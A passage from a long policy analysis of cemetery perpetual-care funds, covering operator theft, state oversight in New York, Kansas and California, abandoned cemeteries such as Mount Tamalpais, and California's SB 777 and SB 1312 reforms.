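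Replacing the family did not fix the problem at United Hebrew. Griffin was already stealing from his clients before he took charge, but nobody had caught him, so a search of criminal records would have found nothing. He was able to send himself $1.9 million in six transfers, and requiring an unrelated director to approve each one might have stopped him at the first.

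## How states supervise the funds and where supervision failed

Legislators in New York, Kansas and California each tightened supervision of care funds after investigators caught operators taking the money. All three states already had laws protecting the funds, but for long periods nobody properly checked whether cemeteries obeyed them.

### New York's 1949 report

In *The Cemetery* (1949), Governor Dewey sent New York's legislature a report by Attorney General Nathaniel Goldstein, who had spent almost a year investigating nonprofit cemetery corporations. The corporations ran about 70 percent of the state's cemeteries. The law barred anyone from profiting from them, but Goldstein found that operators were taking millions of dollars a year.

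Promoters usually owned the land first, then set up a nonprofit cemetery corporation and sold it the land at a price they chose. The corporation paid in certificates of indebtedness, which were promises to pay a fixed sum out of future sales. Some promoters instead took land shares, which gave them a percentage of every plot sale until none were left. The law required directors to pay certificate holders at least half of the proceeds and allowed them to pay shareholders up to half. Only the "balance" went to care, and many directors legally paid out everything, leaving no balance.

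In 1908 two men paid $12,000 down for 112 acres on Long Island, and the seller held a $20,000 mortgage on the land. The two men and the seller then sold it to a cemetery they had organised for $3.2 million in certificates, about 100 times what the land had apparently cost. By 1949 the cemetery had paid out more than $2.2 million on the certificates.

At another cemetery, two officials bought 8,000 plots, with room for 64,000 burials, for less than $18,000, when the going price for a single burial space was $50 to $100. If the law had required the cemetery to put 10 percent of the price into its care fund, the fund would have received less than three cents a space. Insiders can easily get around a minimum deposit set as a share of the price if they can buy cheaply and resell. Goldstein's bill banned buying graves for resale.

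Some families had paid extra for the perpetual care of their plots. Goldstein found that cemeteries frequently mixed this money with their other funds and used it for profit. The law already prohibited this but assigned no official to supervise cemeteries. At one cemetery, whose earlier managers had spent its funds, the trustees sold the job of superintendent for $6,000 a year. The buyer charged plot owners for care and cleared another $40,000 to $50,000 a year.

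Goldstein predicted that operators would take the "last easy dollar", then abandon the cemeteries and "thrust them back upon municipalities". He identified the cemeteries only by initials and did not say how many had been drained. He also wrote that most rural cemeteries and some large urban ones were in fair to good condition.

The legislature responded the same year by creating the Cemetery Board, which had to meet at least monthly, and the post of director of the Division of Cemeteries, with a six-year term. Goldstein's bill also proposed annual financial reports, Board approval of service charges, and the permanent and current maintenance funds that New York cemeteries still have. To fund supervision, each cemetery would pay the lesser of $3 an acre or 5 percent of its gross income, up to $1,000. A 50-acre cemetery would have paid at most $150 a year.

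New York's supervision has partly worked. A routine audit exposed the retirement payment at Lutheran All Faiths in Queens, but in 2017 the Division still could not routinely analyse every cemetery's finances. David Fleming's slides on abandoned cemeteries include a warning, similar to Goldstein's, of a crisis "of previously unimaginable proportions" for taxpayers and lot owners.

### Kansas and the unfunded power to examine

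In 1901 Kansas became one of the first states to make for-profit cemeteries put part of their revenue from grave sales into a maintenance trust (Stalter, *Cemetery Trust*, 2019), but it did not provide for oversight until 1968. In 1965 the attorney general sued the owner of a Texas corporation that controlled nine Kansas cemetery companies. The companies sold graves on long instalment contracts and delayed their trust deposits until customers had finished paying.

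The 1968 law made cemetery companies register with the secretary of state and file a yearly statement on their care funds. It also let the secretary examine their books but provided no money for examinations.

In 2004 the secretary of state tried to audit two cemeteries, in Lawrence and Topeka. Their owner, Mike Graham & Associates, was also in Texas and did not respond to requests for the trust records. Four years later, the local governments took over both cemeteries. Substantial sums were missing from the care funds and from customers' prepayments. The power to examine a cemetery's records is of little use when the records are in another state and there is no budget for obtaining them.

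In 2010 the state found that Fairlawn Burial Park in Hutchinson had spent more than $600,000 of trust money on daily operations. The owner obstructed the investigation and later went to prison for embezzlement. The secretary of state used the public reaction to press for reform. Opponents blocked the first bill, but the legislature passed two others in 2011 and 2012.

Cemeteries in Kansas now report every quarter instead of every year, and so do their trustees. If a cemetery reports deposits of $9,000 and its trustee reports receiving $6,000, the state can see the difference within months, provided someone in the secretary's office reads both reports. The state would still miss a sale that the operator hides from everyone. Stalter expected the state to identify offenders sooner, which is plausible but only a forecast.

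### The end of California's Cemetery Board

California created its Cemetery Board in 1949 and gave it the job of examining care funds. By the early 1990s legislators were holding hearings on why the Board and its counterpart for funeral directors had not acted on complaints of serious wrongdoing. The executive officers of both boards resigned in 1993. The next year, a Senate subcommittee recommended replacing the two boards with a single bureau.

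The legislature was so sure the boards would merge that it gave them only half a year's funding. The merger bill failed and the money ran out, so the state's Department of Consumer Affairs briefly did the Cemetery Board's work at the start of 1995.

The industry agreed to a merged board later that year, according to a 2019 review by the Assembly Committee on Business and Professions and its Senate counterpart. Then evidence emerged of fraud, embezzlement from care funds, mishandled remains and reused graves at cemeteries in Southern California, on a scale that overwhelmed the Board. Assemblymember Jackie Speier withdrew her merger bill because she doubted a combined board would have the resources to handle the crisis. The legislature stopped funding both boards, and the department permanently took over the Cemetery Board's duties on 2 October 1995.

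The Board was therefore already in trouble when the crimes came to light. The crimes ended the plan for another board and left a government department in direct control. That autumn, the state's Legislative Analyst could not obtain even basic information about the cemetery programme, according to a 2024 review by the Assembly Committee on Business and Professions. The programme became the Cemetery and Funeral Bureau in 2000.

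### Annual reports and the price of not filing them

The Cemetery and Funeral Bureau's *2023 Endowment Care Fund and Special Care Fund Report* (2024), the annual form for California cemeteries, covers the number and total price of spaces sold and the deposits made, so the Bureau can check whether a cemetery deposited enough. For 2023 the minimum for a grave was 6 percent of the price or $200; it has since risen to 10 percent or $250. Operators must also disclose any transaction between the fund and the cemetery's officers, employees or shareholders, with its date, amount and reason, and attach an analysis of whether their care charges are high enough for projected upkeep.

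An officer who has stolen from the fund can lie on the form. California therefore also requires an audit signed by an outside accountant, which anyone may inspect. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 68.44.150 Annual report* requires a report on the fund's actual financial condition, but only one cemetery officer has to sign it. Alabama uses two forms, the Alabama Board of Funeral Services' *Report of Endowment Care Sales Activity* (2026) and *Endowment Care Cemetery Annual Trust Reporting* (2023), so its regulator can compare sales with deposits.

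| | California | Alabama | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due | 1 June, or five months after the fiscal year ends | 1 April | 90 days after the year ends |
| What the cemetery files | Report and outside audit | Sales report and trust report | Report signed by an officer or trustee |
| Charge for filing late | $250 extra, plus a fine of up to $400 a month for five months | $50 a day | None in this section |

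A report that is five months late can cost a California cemetery $2,250, while the same delay in Alabama costs about $7,650. An audit can easily cost more than $2,250, so a California operator might save money by not filing if the Bureau did nothing else. The Alabama Board of Funeral Services also told cemeteries in a 2017 notice that it would not renew their certificates to sell pre-need goods until it had received their care-fund reports. That should work well on a cemetery that is still making sales but hardly at all on one that has sold out.

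The Cemetery and Funeral Bureau had to leave six cemeteries out of its 2017 study because they had not filed the reports it needed. Failure to file a trust report was among the five most common reasons for the Bureau's citations, according to the 2019 review, and the Bureau knows least about the funds whose operators don't file. It later asked the legislature to make cemeteries answer the next study's questions, out of the same worry about missing data.

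California also requires a fund to have either a bank as trustee or a bond of at least $50,000 against fraud and dishonesty. The minimum bond would cover less than 1 percent of the average fund in the 2017 study, which held about $6.7 million, and would have covered a tenth of what Dean Dempsey took from Sunnyside.

### Who does the checking

GAO's *Death Care Industry*, a 2003 survey by Congress's audit agency, found that fewer states inspected cemeteries than funeral homes. In the six states the agency studied closely, inspectors tended to check posted licences, price lists and the cleanliness of the premises, none of which would show whether a care fund was intact. GAO's *Death Services* found in 2011 that regulation still varied between states and that officials disagreed about whether the federal government should do more.

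California's Bureau must make at least one unannounced visit to each licensed cemetery every year. In 2022–23 it had 27.5 positions, including eight field staff and six auditors. On average, each member of the field staff covered about 189 licensed premises, including funeral homes and crematories, and they also investigated complaints. The audit unit had nine people in 2019, three of them in temporary posts.

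The Bureau's six auditors were responsible for more than $3 billion in care funds and pre-need trusts. The Bureau spent about $1.27 million on auditing that year, or roughly 42 cents for every $1,000 it oversaw. According to the California Legislature's analysis of *SB 1312*, the law requires the Bureau to examine each care fund at a minimum interval and whenever it thinks an examination is necessary. The Bureau issued 228 citations in 2022–23, with an average fine of about $434. The Assembly Committee on Business and Professions noted that most of the Bureau's citations appeared to be for minor offences, such as not displaying a licence.

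In serious cases, discipline came an average of 760 days after the complaint, against a target of 540. Clayton Smart moved the money out of the Michigan trusts within weeks, so a process that takes two years can punish a theft like his but is too slow to stop it.

### Why revoking a licence ends the regulator's power

Revoking an embalmer's licence protects the public by stopping the embalmer's work, but a cemetery's graves still need care after the state revokes its licence. The owner can no longer sell spaces, vaults or markers, which paid for much of the upkeep, and most California care funds are too small to replace that revenue.

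When the Bureau revokes a cemetery's license, it also loses most of its authority there. Its maintenance standards come from a law that applies to licensed cemeteries, so it can't cite an unlicensed owner for dead grass. It can still approve burials for people who had already bought their spaces, but it does not take control of the land, which becomes a matter for the city or county. The Bureau's most severe penalty therefore leaves it with less influence over the grounds than a warning letter would, which gives it a good reason to prefer warnings. In the five years before the 2024 review, it formally disciplined only three cemeteries for poor maintenance.

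After a cemetery's licence is revoked, its care fund remains a trust, and the Bureau can take the fund into conservatorship under certain conditions. But in 2024 the Bureau told legislators that the law did not clearly require it to do so when a cemetery lost its licence or was abandoned by its owner. It feared that an unlicensed group might take over a fund and spend all of it, and asked for a rule that would put such funds into its care automatically. The gap in supervision is wider when a cemetery is sold to a religious body, because the Bureau then has no jurisdiction over the cemetery or its trust funds.

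Legislators have since sped up their response. The Cemetery and Funeral Bureau's *Legislation Update* (2026) reports that a 2025 law moved a working group on abandoned cemeteries up from July 2027 to March 2026 and made its report due on 1 June 2026. The Senate voted 38 to 0 for a bill that would give local governments title to abandoned cemeteries, and the Assembly was considering it by July, according to the Assembly Committee on Local Government's *SB 1312* (2026).

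### Which controls have evidence behind them

The known cases most strongly support audits by someone the operator doesn't control. A state audit found the Queens payment, and state investigators uncovered the misuse at Fairlawn. Under California's rule, the findings of the Queens cemetery's private auditor would have gone to the regulator as well as the board.

Operators' own annual reports have been less useful for detecting theft. None of the thefts described earlier is known to have come to light through one. A regulator may learn more from a missing report than from a filed one. The owners of the failed Kansas cemeteries, for example, ignored or obstructed requests for information while money was missing. Some late filers will only be short of staff, but a regulator could quickly tell them from operators hiding a shortfall by calling the trustee.

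An independent trustee is useful if it can refuse instructions. In Michigan, trustees must now refuse an owner's request for principal without a court order. Site inspections can find neglected grounds, but a well-kept cemetery can still have a depleted fund.

These few cases can't show how many thefts the rules prevented. Comparing theft rates between states wouldn't show it either, because a state that audits more will find more thefts. I put the most weight on Kansas, which had the legal power to examine books for 36 years before two protracted audits showed how little it could do with that power. AARP, the association for older Americans, recommends independent audits of every trust and enough funding for field audits, and the funding matters at least as much as the independent audits.

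### What supervision costs

The industry complains mainly about cost and red tape, as in Fleming's criticism of New York's rules. In 2022 California's two main trade associations opposed the Bureau's first fee increase in more than 25 years, arguing that the state had not consulted them enough. At the time, the Bureau was on course to run out of money within a year.

Small cemeteries have a fair complaint about the cost of supervision. A California cemetery pays $750 a year for its licence and a $500 filing fee. Together these take 39 percent of the yearly income of a $100,000 fund earning 3.23 percent, not counting the accountant's bill. For the average fund in the 2017 study, they took about half of 1 percent of income. A charge based on the size of the fund would be easier on small cemeteries, though they would still need an audit.

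Some California cemeteries, while cutting staff and visiting hours, have responded by handing their care funds to the Bureau, which spares them the annual audit. That moves the work to a regulator that expected to run out of money in 2028–29 even after the 2022 increase.

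## How cemeteries are abandoned and what local governments take on

Operators seldom abandon a cemetery all at once. When sales slow, the operator lays off groundskeepers and puts off repairs. Families complain, and the regulator issues citations. Eventually the operator gives up or loses its licence. The care fund is then almost the cemetery's only source of income, and there may be nobody left with the right to spend it.

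Senator Laura Richardson, who wrote two recent California laws on abandoned cemeteries, told fellow senators that private owners often abandon a cemetery once it is full because it no longer makes money, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development* (2026). That may explain many cases, but it doesn't fit some of the best-known recent ones. Nobody was ready to take over when an owner in Carson stopped work because of health problems, when one in San Rafael lost his licence while families were still burying about 40 people a year in his cemetery, or when one in Maryland died without naming a successor.

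### Giving up the licence

A private cemetery in California typically needs two licences, one for whoever owns or controls the land and one for the person who manages it. The Cemetery and Funeral Bureau's *Abandoned Cemeteries Report* of 1 June 2026 describes what happens when these licences end. Craig and Thompson (2026) reproduced the report in *Legislative Update Report* for a local commission in Riverside County.

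The Bureau rarely revokes a licence. It usually tries probation first, and many operators cancel their licences or agree to surrender them before the case ends. An operator who does this keeps the land and, as after a revocation, no longer has to meet the Bureau's maintenance standards. State law doesn't stop the owner from locking the gates.

Ninety days after the licence ends, the Bureau must take title to the care fund, collect the cemetery's books and act as conservator. In 2024 the Bureau questioned whether the law required it to protect such funds, and this rule makes clear that it does.

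Conservatorship protects the principal from a bad operator, but it doesn't ensure that anyone maintains the cemetery. The Bureau has no authority over the land, and it can pay the fund's income only to a licensed operator, a city or a county. If no operator wants the cemetery and the local governments decline to help, nobody can receive the income. Volunteers who mow the grounds can't claim any of it, even if they have formed a nonprofit. In the Bureau's words, "maintenance is not performed, and the funds are not fully utilized."

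Suppose a conserved fund holds $1 million and earns 4 percent a year. If nobody qualifies for the income and the Bureau reinvests it, the fund will hold about $1.12 million after three years. That is more than it held when the cemetery was open, but the roads and headstones will have gone unrepaired the whole time.

### Finding somebody to do the work

California law offers a few ways to get work done at an unlicensed cemetery, all of them optional or short-term. A 2015 law lets a court appoint a temporary manager but doesn't make clear who should ask for one. The manager must hold a licence, and the owner can oppose the appointment. A member of the Bureau's working group said the process is often long and many local authorities can't afford the costs.

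The judge sets the manager's pay after considering the fund's income. A $300,000 fund yielding 4 percent earns $12,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for a part-time manager, let alone a mowing crew. The Bureau wrote that most small funds can't pay a manager, so whoever takes the job is a volunteer.

AB 651, the 2021 law that raised the minimum deposit, also lets a county step in if no manager has taken charge after six months. A county that does so must keep the grounds open, mow and prune, clear rubbish and supply water, and it can recover the cost from the fund's available income. In July 2026 the California Legislature's analysts wrote that it was unclear whether any county had ever used this power. Cities and counties can also act against dangers to public health or safety, but that authority covers emergencies more than regular upkeep.

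The absent owner keeps the title under all of these arrangements. A county can auction the land after five years of unpaid property tax, or take it by eminent domain, the power to acquire private land for public use. Both processes require a lot of legal work and staff time, and the Bureau doubts that anyone would bid at the auction.

A buyer would inherit burial contracts that the old owner never fulfilled, and possibly back taxes, lawsuits, missing records and years of neglected repairs. An old cemetery with few spaces left offers little in return, unlike the Indiana cemeteries that StoneMor rescued.

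The Bureau's working group suggested making the purchase more attractive by freeing a new owner from the old owner's property taxes and liability for the old owner's mistakes, and by allowing about five years to bring the grounds up to standard. The group also suggested that these owners report on their care funds every three or five years instead of every year. Less frequent reporting would save a small cemetery some money, but it would also give a dishonest new owner more time to steal, and several of the thefts described earlier went on for five years or more.

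### Lincoln Memorial Park

Lincoln Memorial Park, in Carson, Los Angeles County, dates from 1934. In August 2023 members of the public told the Bureau that the cemetery had closed its gates. On 8 August the Bureau confirmed that the operator had stopped maintaining the cemetery. When the Bureau contacted the operator, the operator asked to cancel its licences.

The Bureau took the care fund into conservatorship, approved a burial and began looking for a temporary manager. Neither the city nor the county could provide ongoing care. Existing law would have let the county take over maintenance after six months and bill the fund, but did not require it to.

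Richardson, whose district includes Carson, described abandoned cemeteries there to the Senate committee in August 2026. She said the weeds came up to her hip. Thieves had broken into mausoleums to steal jewellery and removed grave markers, some of which turned up inside the graves. There was no money for proper security, so volunteers tried guard dogs at night, and somebody killed the dogs. She did not name the cemetery in that part of her speech, but she had described vandalism, theft and desecration at Lincoln in a statement supporting her bill.

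Closing the gates probably made Lincoln harder to rescue. It kept out relatives, who are the most likely to notice and report damage, but not thieves. Each break-in added to the repairs a new operator would have to pay for, so a manager who might have taken the job in the autumn of 2023 would find it much less appealing three years later. The state has since put some money into Lincoln, and Marin County's *Restoring Mt. Tamalpais Cemetery* (2026) cites that funding as a precedent for the county's own request.

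### Mount Tamalpais

In 2022 the Bureau began enforcement against the owner of Mount Tamalpais Cemetery, which is about 150 years old and lies in San Rafael, north of San Francisco. The case concerned financial management, missing reports and poor maintenance, and it also covered three other cemeteries he controlled: Evergreen in Oakland, Skyview Memorial Lawn in Vallejo and Chapel of the Light in Fresno. Investigators found that he had diverted millions of dollars of care money into improper investments and personal expenses.

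The owner appealed and lost in court in early 2025. That March the Bureau ordered all four cemeteries to stop doing business and took control of their care funds, which held about $52 million, according to Marin County's *Ongoing Legislative Issues*. In October it appointed a corporate trustee to invest the Mount Tamalpais fund so that it would produce income for upkeep.

Mount Tamalpais and three other cemeteries share about $52 million, although a television report by Vacar, *Complaints of neglect at Bay Area cemetery*, gave the impression that Mount Tamalpais alone had a $50 million fund. The average is about $13 million per cemetery, nearly twice the average fund in California's 2017 study. At that study's two yields, $52 million would earn between $1.8 million and $2.4 million a year.

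In April 2026 Marin County reported that families and volunteers were doing nearly all of the maintenance at Mount Tamalpais. The grass was so high in places that relatives had trouble finding headstones, and gophers had damaged graves. At one of the cemetery's two Jewish burial grounds, which belongs to Congregation Kol Shofar, gopher holes made it dangerous for elderly mourners to walk to a funeral. The congregation's rabbi told Vacar that several members no longer intended to use their plots.

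The cemetery is unusual because burials continue. The owner kept his funeral licence when he lost his cemetery licence, so he can still bury people who have already bought plots. He does so about ten times a quarter, and families complain of cancelled services and managers who don't respond. Hundreds of these plots are still unused. If 400 remain, burials will continue for ten years at the present rate, so the cemetery will need someone to dig graves as well as mow.

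Mount Tamalpais shows that even a large fund can't maintain a cemetery by itself. The owner has no cemetery licence, so he has no right to the fund's income. The Bureau holds the money but can't send a crew to mow the grounds. The county could have claimed reimbursement for maintaining them, but it did not want a lasting responsibility for private land. Sackett (2025), then president of the county's board of supervisors, wrote that another private cemetery in Marin might have been able to take over, but that the state had no mechanism for it.

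Taxpayers have therefore started to pay. The San Rafael Fire Department and a local wildfire agency cleared hazardous vegetation in and around the cemetery to protect the surrounding neighbourhoods. Marin asked the state for $2 million to stabilise the grounds, and the 2026–27 budget included $1.8 million. This one-off grant is about what the four care funds together could earn in a year. It could repair damage from several years of neglect but won't pay for regular maintenance.

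### Who steps in elsewhere

New York leaves its towns less choice than California leaves its counties. Section 291 of the state's Town Law gives many old burial grounds to the town, which must cut the grass and weeds there a few times a year. The Florida contractors mentioned earlier cut the grass 39 times a year, so a New York town can comply with the law and still have a cemetery that looks neglected for most of the summer.

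In Indiana, township trustees, elected officials who also administer local poor relief, must maintain deteriorating cemeteries that have no money of their own. This duty covers only cemeteries that already existed in early 1939, so a newer one whose operator has drained its care fund doesn't qualify. The local governments that took over the two Kansas cemeteries in 2008 had to maintain them with depleted care funds.

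The last recorded owner of Mount Zion, a cemetery of nearly 16 acres in Lansdowne, Maryland, died in 2022 without naming a successor, according to WMAR-2 News' *Families struggle to maintain overgrown Mt. Zion Cemetery*. State officials have searched legal documents and newspaper notices going back to 1903 but have not found out who owns it now.

Baltimore County has placed about $40,000 in liens on Mount Zion since 2022, for fines and mowing. A lien lets the county collect its money when somebody sells the land, so it is of little use while nobody knows who could sell it. The county last cut the grass in April 2025. At the Florida contractors' price, adjusted for inflation, one cut of 16 acres would cost about $1,300 and a full year of mowing about $50,000, which is more than the four years of liens combined.

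Volunteers were doing the work in May 2026. One said the crew sometimes mowed until ten at night by the lights of a business across the street. Some visitors couldn't find their relatives' flat markers in the grass, so a child walked around tapping the ground to locate them.

A second Maryland cemetery, Western Star in Catonsville, declined after its original owner died, according to WMAR-2 News' *Families frustrated after historic cemetery in Catonsville left overgrown*. The founder of the volunteer group said the owner had also been Mount Zion's groundskeeper, so his death may have hurt both cemeteries. The phone number on Western Star's signs no longer works.

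Maryland created a rescue fund for abandoned cemeteries in 2025, but David Zinner, who sits on the state's cemetery advisory board, told WMAR that it had not received any money. The state was still writing the fund's regulations and hoped to raise donations. Delaware's rescue fund receives a share of death certificate fees, which is a more dependable source.

A second Maryland law, due to take effect on 1 October 2026, lets local governments acquire an abandoned cemetery when nobody can establish who owns it, then transfer it to a nonprofit or a group of descendants. Finding the right people and going to court could still take months. According to testimony on the bill, *SB234*, "abandoned" here mainly describes the ownership rather than the condition of the grounds, so even a well-kept cemetery can qualify if its owner can't be traced, and one whose known owner refuses to mow may not. California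 had the opposite problem, because the state usually knew who the owner was.

Public ownership does not guarantee good care either. A public district has run the Santa Margarita Cemetery in San Luis Obispo County, California, since 1909. After a complaint, members of the county's civil grand jury, a panel of citizens that examines local government, visited in September 2025 and found the grounds "disorderly", with no signs or posted map for finding graves. A grand jury had told the district in 2021–22 to set up a website, but the district did so only in February 2026, according to KEYT's *SLO County Grand Jury Report Details Needed Maintenance at Santa Margarita Cemetery* (2026).

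The grand jury asked for a written plan by December 2026 to improve the water system and paving and control vermin. These problems are mild compared with those at Mount Tamalpais, and the jurors had seen a well-kept cemetery nearby. Santa Margarita has a board that must publish its agendas, and families can complain to a grand jury. Families with relatives buried at Mount Zion have no such body to turn to, because nobody knows who runs the cemetery.

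### Why counties fought SB 777

Richardson's first bill on the subject, SB 777, would have given each abandoned cemetery to a local agency. Under an early draft published by LegiPlex, each county's local agency formation commission, which oversees the boundaries of cities and special districts, would have had six months to pick the agency. That agency would then have owned the land, received the care fund and become responsible for upkeep.

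Families had good reasons to want a compulsory owner, which would have given them somebody to call. At the Bureau's public meeting in December 2025, most comments came from people upset by the state of the graves they visited. Some worried about funerals they had already paid for, particularly where their religion requires prompt burial. Others asked who would be liable if a visitor was hurt.

Local governments objected mainly to the cost. Marin County Board of Supervisors' *Opposition to SB 777 (Richardson)* (2025) called the bill an "unsustainable and unfunded burden". The legislature amended it to fund grants for local agencies by raising fees on everyone the Bureau licenses, but Marin still opposed it. OC LAFCO's *Legislative Report* (2025), a summary by Orange County's formation commission, listed the state associations of counties, cities and special districts among the bill's opponents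 in July. By September the cemetery industry's association had joined them, perhaps because its members would have paid the higher fees. Neither report listed a supporter.

The cost to a county depends on the standard of care. Suppose a county took over a 20-acre cemetery with average upkeep costs and an average share of them covered by its fund. Using the figures from California's 2017 study, full upkeep would cost about $340,000 a year, of which the fund would pay about $150,000 and the county $190,000. If the county only mowed the grass, at the Florida contractors' price, the cost would be about $48,000, which the fund could cover in full. An abandoned cemetery is likely to have a weaker fund than average, but its county could still limit the bill by doing less.

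One option the Bureau's working group discussed was to declare an abandoned cemetery a pioneer memorial cemetery and spend only what the fund earns. California already has a similar procedure that lets a city or county turn old cemeteries without care funds into memorial parks. The working group's option would remove most of the counties' financial objection, but it would disappoint families who paid for better care than the fund can now buy.

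Counties also objected to improving somebody else's property. If a county spent $500,000 on drains, roads and fences at a private cemetery, the owner could sell it for more and keep the difference. The working group thought this might encourage owners to neglect their land and wait for the county to repair it. The Bureau's report weakens this argument, because it also describes small abandoned cemeteries as almost worthless to buyers. The risk is greater where there are unsold graves or a good care fund, because a restored cemetery could attract a licensed operator. Requiring owners to give up title before the county starts work would solve the problem whether or not the cemetery could be sold.

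Some opponents argued that the bill dealt with cemeteries only after they had failed. The criticism is fair, because helping a struggling operator costs less than replacing one. The working group later recommended warning local governments and possible buyers when a cemetery is close to abandonment. It also suggested penalties for owners who abandon a cemetery, such as losing the land and any other funeral licences they hold. Losing other licences would matter to an owner like Mount Tamalpais's, who still has a funeral business.

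The legislature removed the transfer of ownership from SB 777. The version the governor approved on 11 October 2025 only required the working group to meet sooner and report by June 2026 (Cemetery and Funeral Bureau, *Senate Bill No. 777*, 2025).

### What SB 1312 changed

Richardson tried again in 2026 with SB 1312, and this time it became law. The secretary of state recorded it as chapter 696 on 27 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless it contains an urgency clause or names another date, under the general rule described in *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026), a bulletin from RCRC, an association of rural counties.

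The bill changed a good deal along the way. The version before the Assembly in early July let either a city or a county declare a cemetery abandoned. The cemetery had to have been without a licence for at least a year, and the title would have moved only after another year. A separate process would have let courts arrange the transfer. The California Legislature's summary of the final law describes a shorter procedure in which the county makes the decision:

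1. The county determines that a formerly licensed cemetery is abandoned. The Bureau must already have conserved its care fund, and the property must be harming public health, safety or welfare.
2. The county gives the owner 90 days' written notice to correct the problems.
3. If the owner fails to do so, the county must declare the cemetery abandoned, and the land may then pass to the county.
4. Within three years of that transfer, the county takes over the care fund and keeps it in a special account that it may spend only on the cemetery.

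A county could therefore gain title within months of its first letter, whereas a tax auction takes at least five years. The county can also become the owner before it spends anything on major repairs, which answers the objection about improving private land.

The next table compares the main versions.

| Version | Who would own the cemetery | Can the county refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 777, early 2025 draft | A local agency selected by a commission | No |
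| SB 777, as enacted in 2025 | The existing owner | No new duty to refuse |
| SB 1312, June 2026 draft | The city or county that declared it abandoned | Yes |
| SB 1312, as enacted in 2026 | The county | Yes, by not finding that the cemetery is abandoned |

The final column shows the law's main weakness for families. Once a county finds that a cemetery is abandoned, it must send the notice and, if the owner does nothing, make the declaration. But the summary does not mention any duty to make that finding, and a county that expects to lose money has a reason not to. When Senator Steven Choi asked what would happen if a local government refused, Richardson said she hoped access to the care fund would persuade counties to accept, and that a formation commission could otherwise assign the cemetery to a public cemetery district. She also promised a third bill next year.

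Cemetery districts are unlikely to volunteer to take over abandoned cemeteries. California's 256 districts depend partly on local taxes and charges. The California Special Districts Association told the legislature that under Proposition 218, a 1996 ballot measure, a district must win approval from voters or property owners before raising most of these. A district that accepted a ruined cemetery could end up with higher costs and no way to pay for them. At the association's request, an Assembly committee proposed that no district should have to take one without its board's consent.

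Marin County Board of Supervisors' *June 19 Support for SB 1312 (Richardson)* (2026) backed the bill because the county expected to pass Mount Tamalpais on to a nonprofit or a licensed operator. Late amendments removed the broader route for such transfers. A county can still hire a nonprofit to care for and manage an abandoned cemetery, but the county remains the owner. The nonprofit does not need a licence if it carries out only prepaid burials and sells no new graves. Such a nonprofit will have no sales income, and the Bureau will not supervise it as it would a licensed cemetery, so the county will have to check its spending.

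Marin then sponsored AB 929, a companion law for Mount Tamalpais alone, which the governor also signed in September 2026. It lets the county give the cemetery to a nonprofit or licensed operator, and temporarily protects the new owner from claims over the old owner's conduct. The law expires on 1 January 2029, so if the county acquired the land early in 2027, it would have about two years to stabilise the grounds and find a successor. SB 1312 allows the care fund to be transferred up to three years after the land, so the new owner could conceivably take over before the county has the money.

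The three-year limit could cause similar trouble in other counties, which may own a cemetery for some time while the Bureau still holds its fund. In the meantime, counties would presumably rely on reimbursement from the fund's income. The summary also limits spending from the fund to care, maintenance and "embellishment" but doesn't specify whether the principal must stay intact. Older California law allows only the income to be spent, and the legislature may have meant that rule to continue. If it no longer applies, a county short of cash could use up a cemetery's fund on one large repair.

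A county that acquired several cemeteries might want to combine their funds to earn better returns. The working group considered this, but the Bureau warned that nobody could separate the money again if a new owner later took over one of the cemeteries. Keeping separate records for each cemetery, as Texas requires when trustees pool care funds, would avoid this problem.

The summary of SB 1312 includes no new money for upkeep, so the measure will help most where a cemetery has a decent fund but no one who can lawfully receive it. Mount Tamalpais fits that description, and its owner has publicly said he is willing to give the property to the county. As of 1 October 2026, the owner and the county were discussing a transfer but had not reached an agreement, and the county said it did not intend to keep the cemetery permanently. Los Angeles County will probably be able to begin the same process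 for Lincoln, in Carson, in January 2027, almost three and a half years after that cemetery closed its gates.

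## How common failure is and which cemeteries stay maintained

Most of what people know about failed care funds comes from cases like Lincoln and Mount Tamalpais, which have been in the news for years. Judging how often cemeteries fail also requires knowing how many could have failed over the same period. California is the best place to find that number, because a single office licenses its private care-fund cemeteries and publishes how many there are.

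### Counting lost licences in California

The Cemetery and Funeral Bureau's 2024 review gives the number of licensed cemeteries at the end of each fiscal year and the number of new licences issued. The Bureau did not publish how many licences ended, but that number can be calculated from these figures.

| Year to June | Licensed cemeteries at year end | New licences | Licences that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
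| 2019 | 193 | 2 | Not known |
| 2020 | 193 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 194 | 11 | 10 |
| 2022 | 193 | 2 | 3 |
| 2023 | 192 | 10 | 11 |

In the last four of these years, 24 licences ended, or six a year. For 193 cemeteries, that is a yearly rate of 3.1 percent. At that rate, half of California's cemetery licences would end in about 22 years.

However, most of the 24 cemeteries probably didn't close. Licences ended and began in batches of about ten in the same year, as would happen if a company bought a group of cemeteries and had to license them again. If all 23 new licences replaced old ones, only one cemetery dropped out, a rate of 0.13 percent a year, or about a twenty-fourth of the first figure. The true rate is probably nearer this lower figure because new private cemeteries are rare, but if some of the new licences went to cemeteries that had never held one, more of the old ones closed.

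The four years also end just before the trouble started, as Lincoln's operator gave up in August 2023, weeks after the last count. In the California Legislature's July 2026 analysis of SB 1312, Senator Richardson put the number of private cemeteries at 187, which is 192 minus Lincoln and the four cemeteries that Mount Tamalpais's owner controlled. The match may be partly luck, because other cemeteries could have gained or lost licences in the meantime.

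By her figure, the total fell by six between June 2019 and mid-2026, which is 0.86 cemeteries a year, or about 0.45 percent. If the rate held, a little over a third of the cemeteries would fail within a century and half within about 150 years. The Bureau licensed 195 cemeteries at the time of its 2017 study, and the drop to 187 over about nine years gives almost the same rate.

### Why four in one year is not a rate

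The Legislature's analysis lists four care funds, out of 190, that a court placed under the Bureau's control in 2025, or 2.1 percent. If California lost 2.1 percent of its remaining cemeteries every year, half would be gone in about 33 years, or in about 24 if it lost four a year instead.

Neither forecast fits the recent past. If 2.1 percent had failed every year since the 2017 study, California would have lost about 34 cemeteries, but the total fell by eight. The four funds belonged to cemeteries with the same owner, so the court's action was closer to one failure than to four. Counting by owner, there were two known failures in seven years, Lincoln's and Mount Tamalpais's. With so few failures, the data are consistent with a long-run average anywhere between one a year and one every 29 years.

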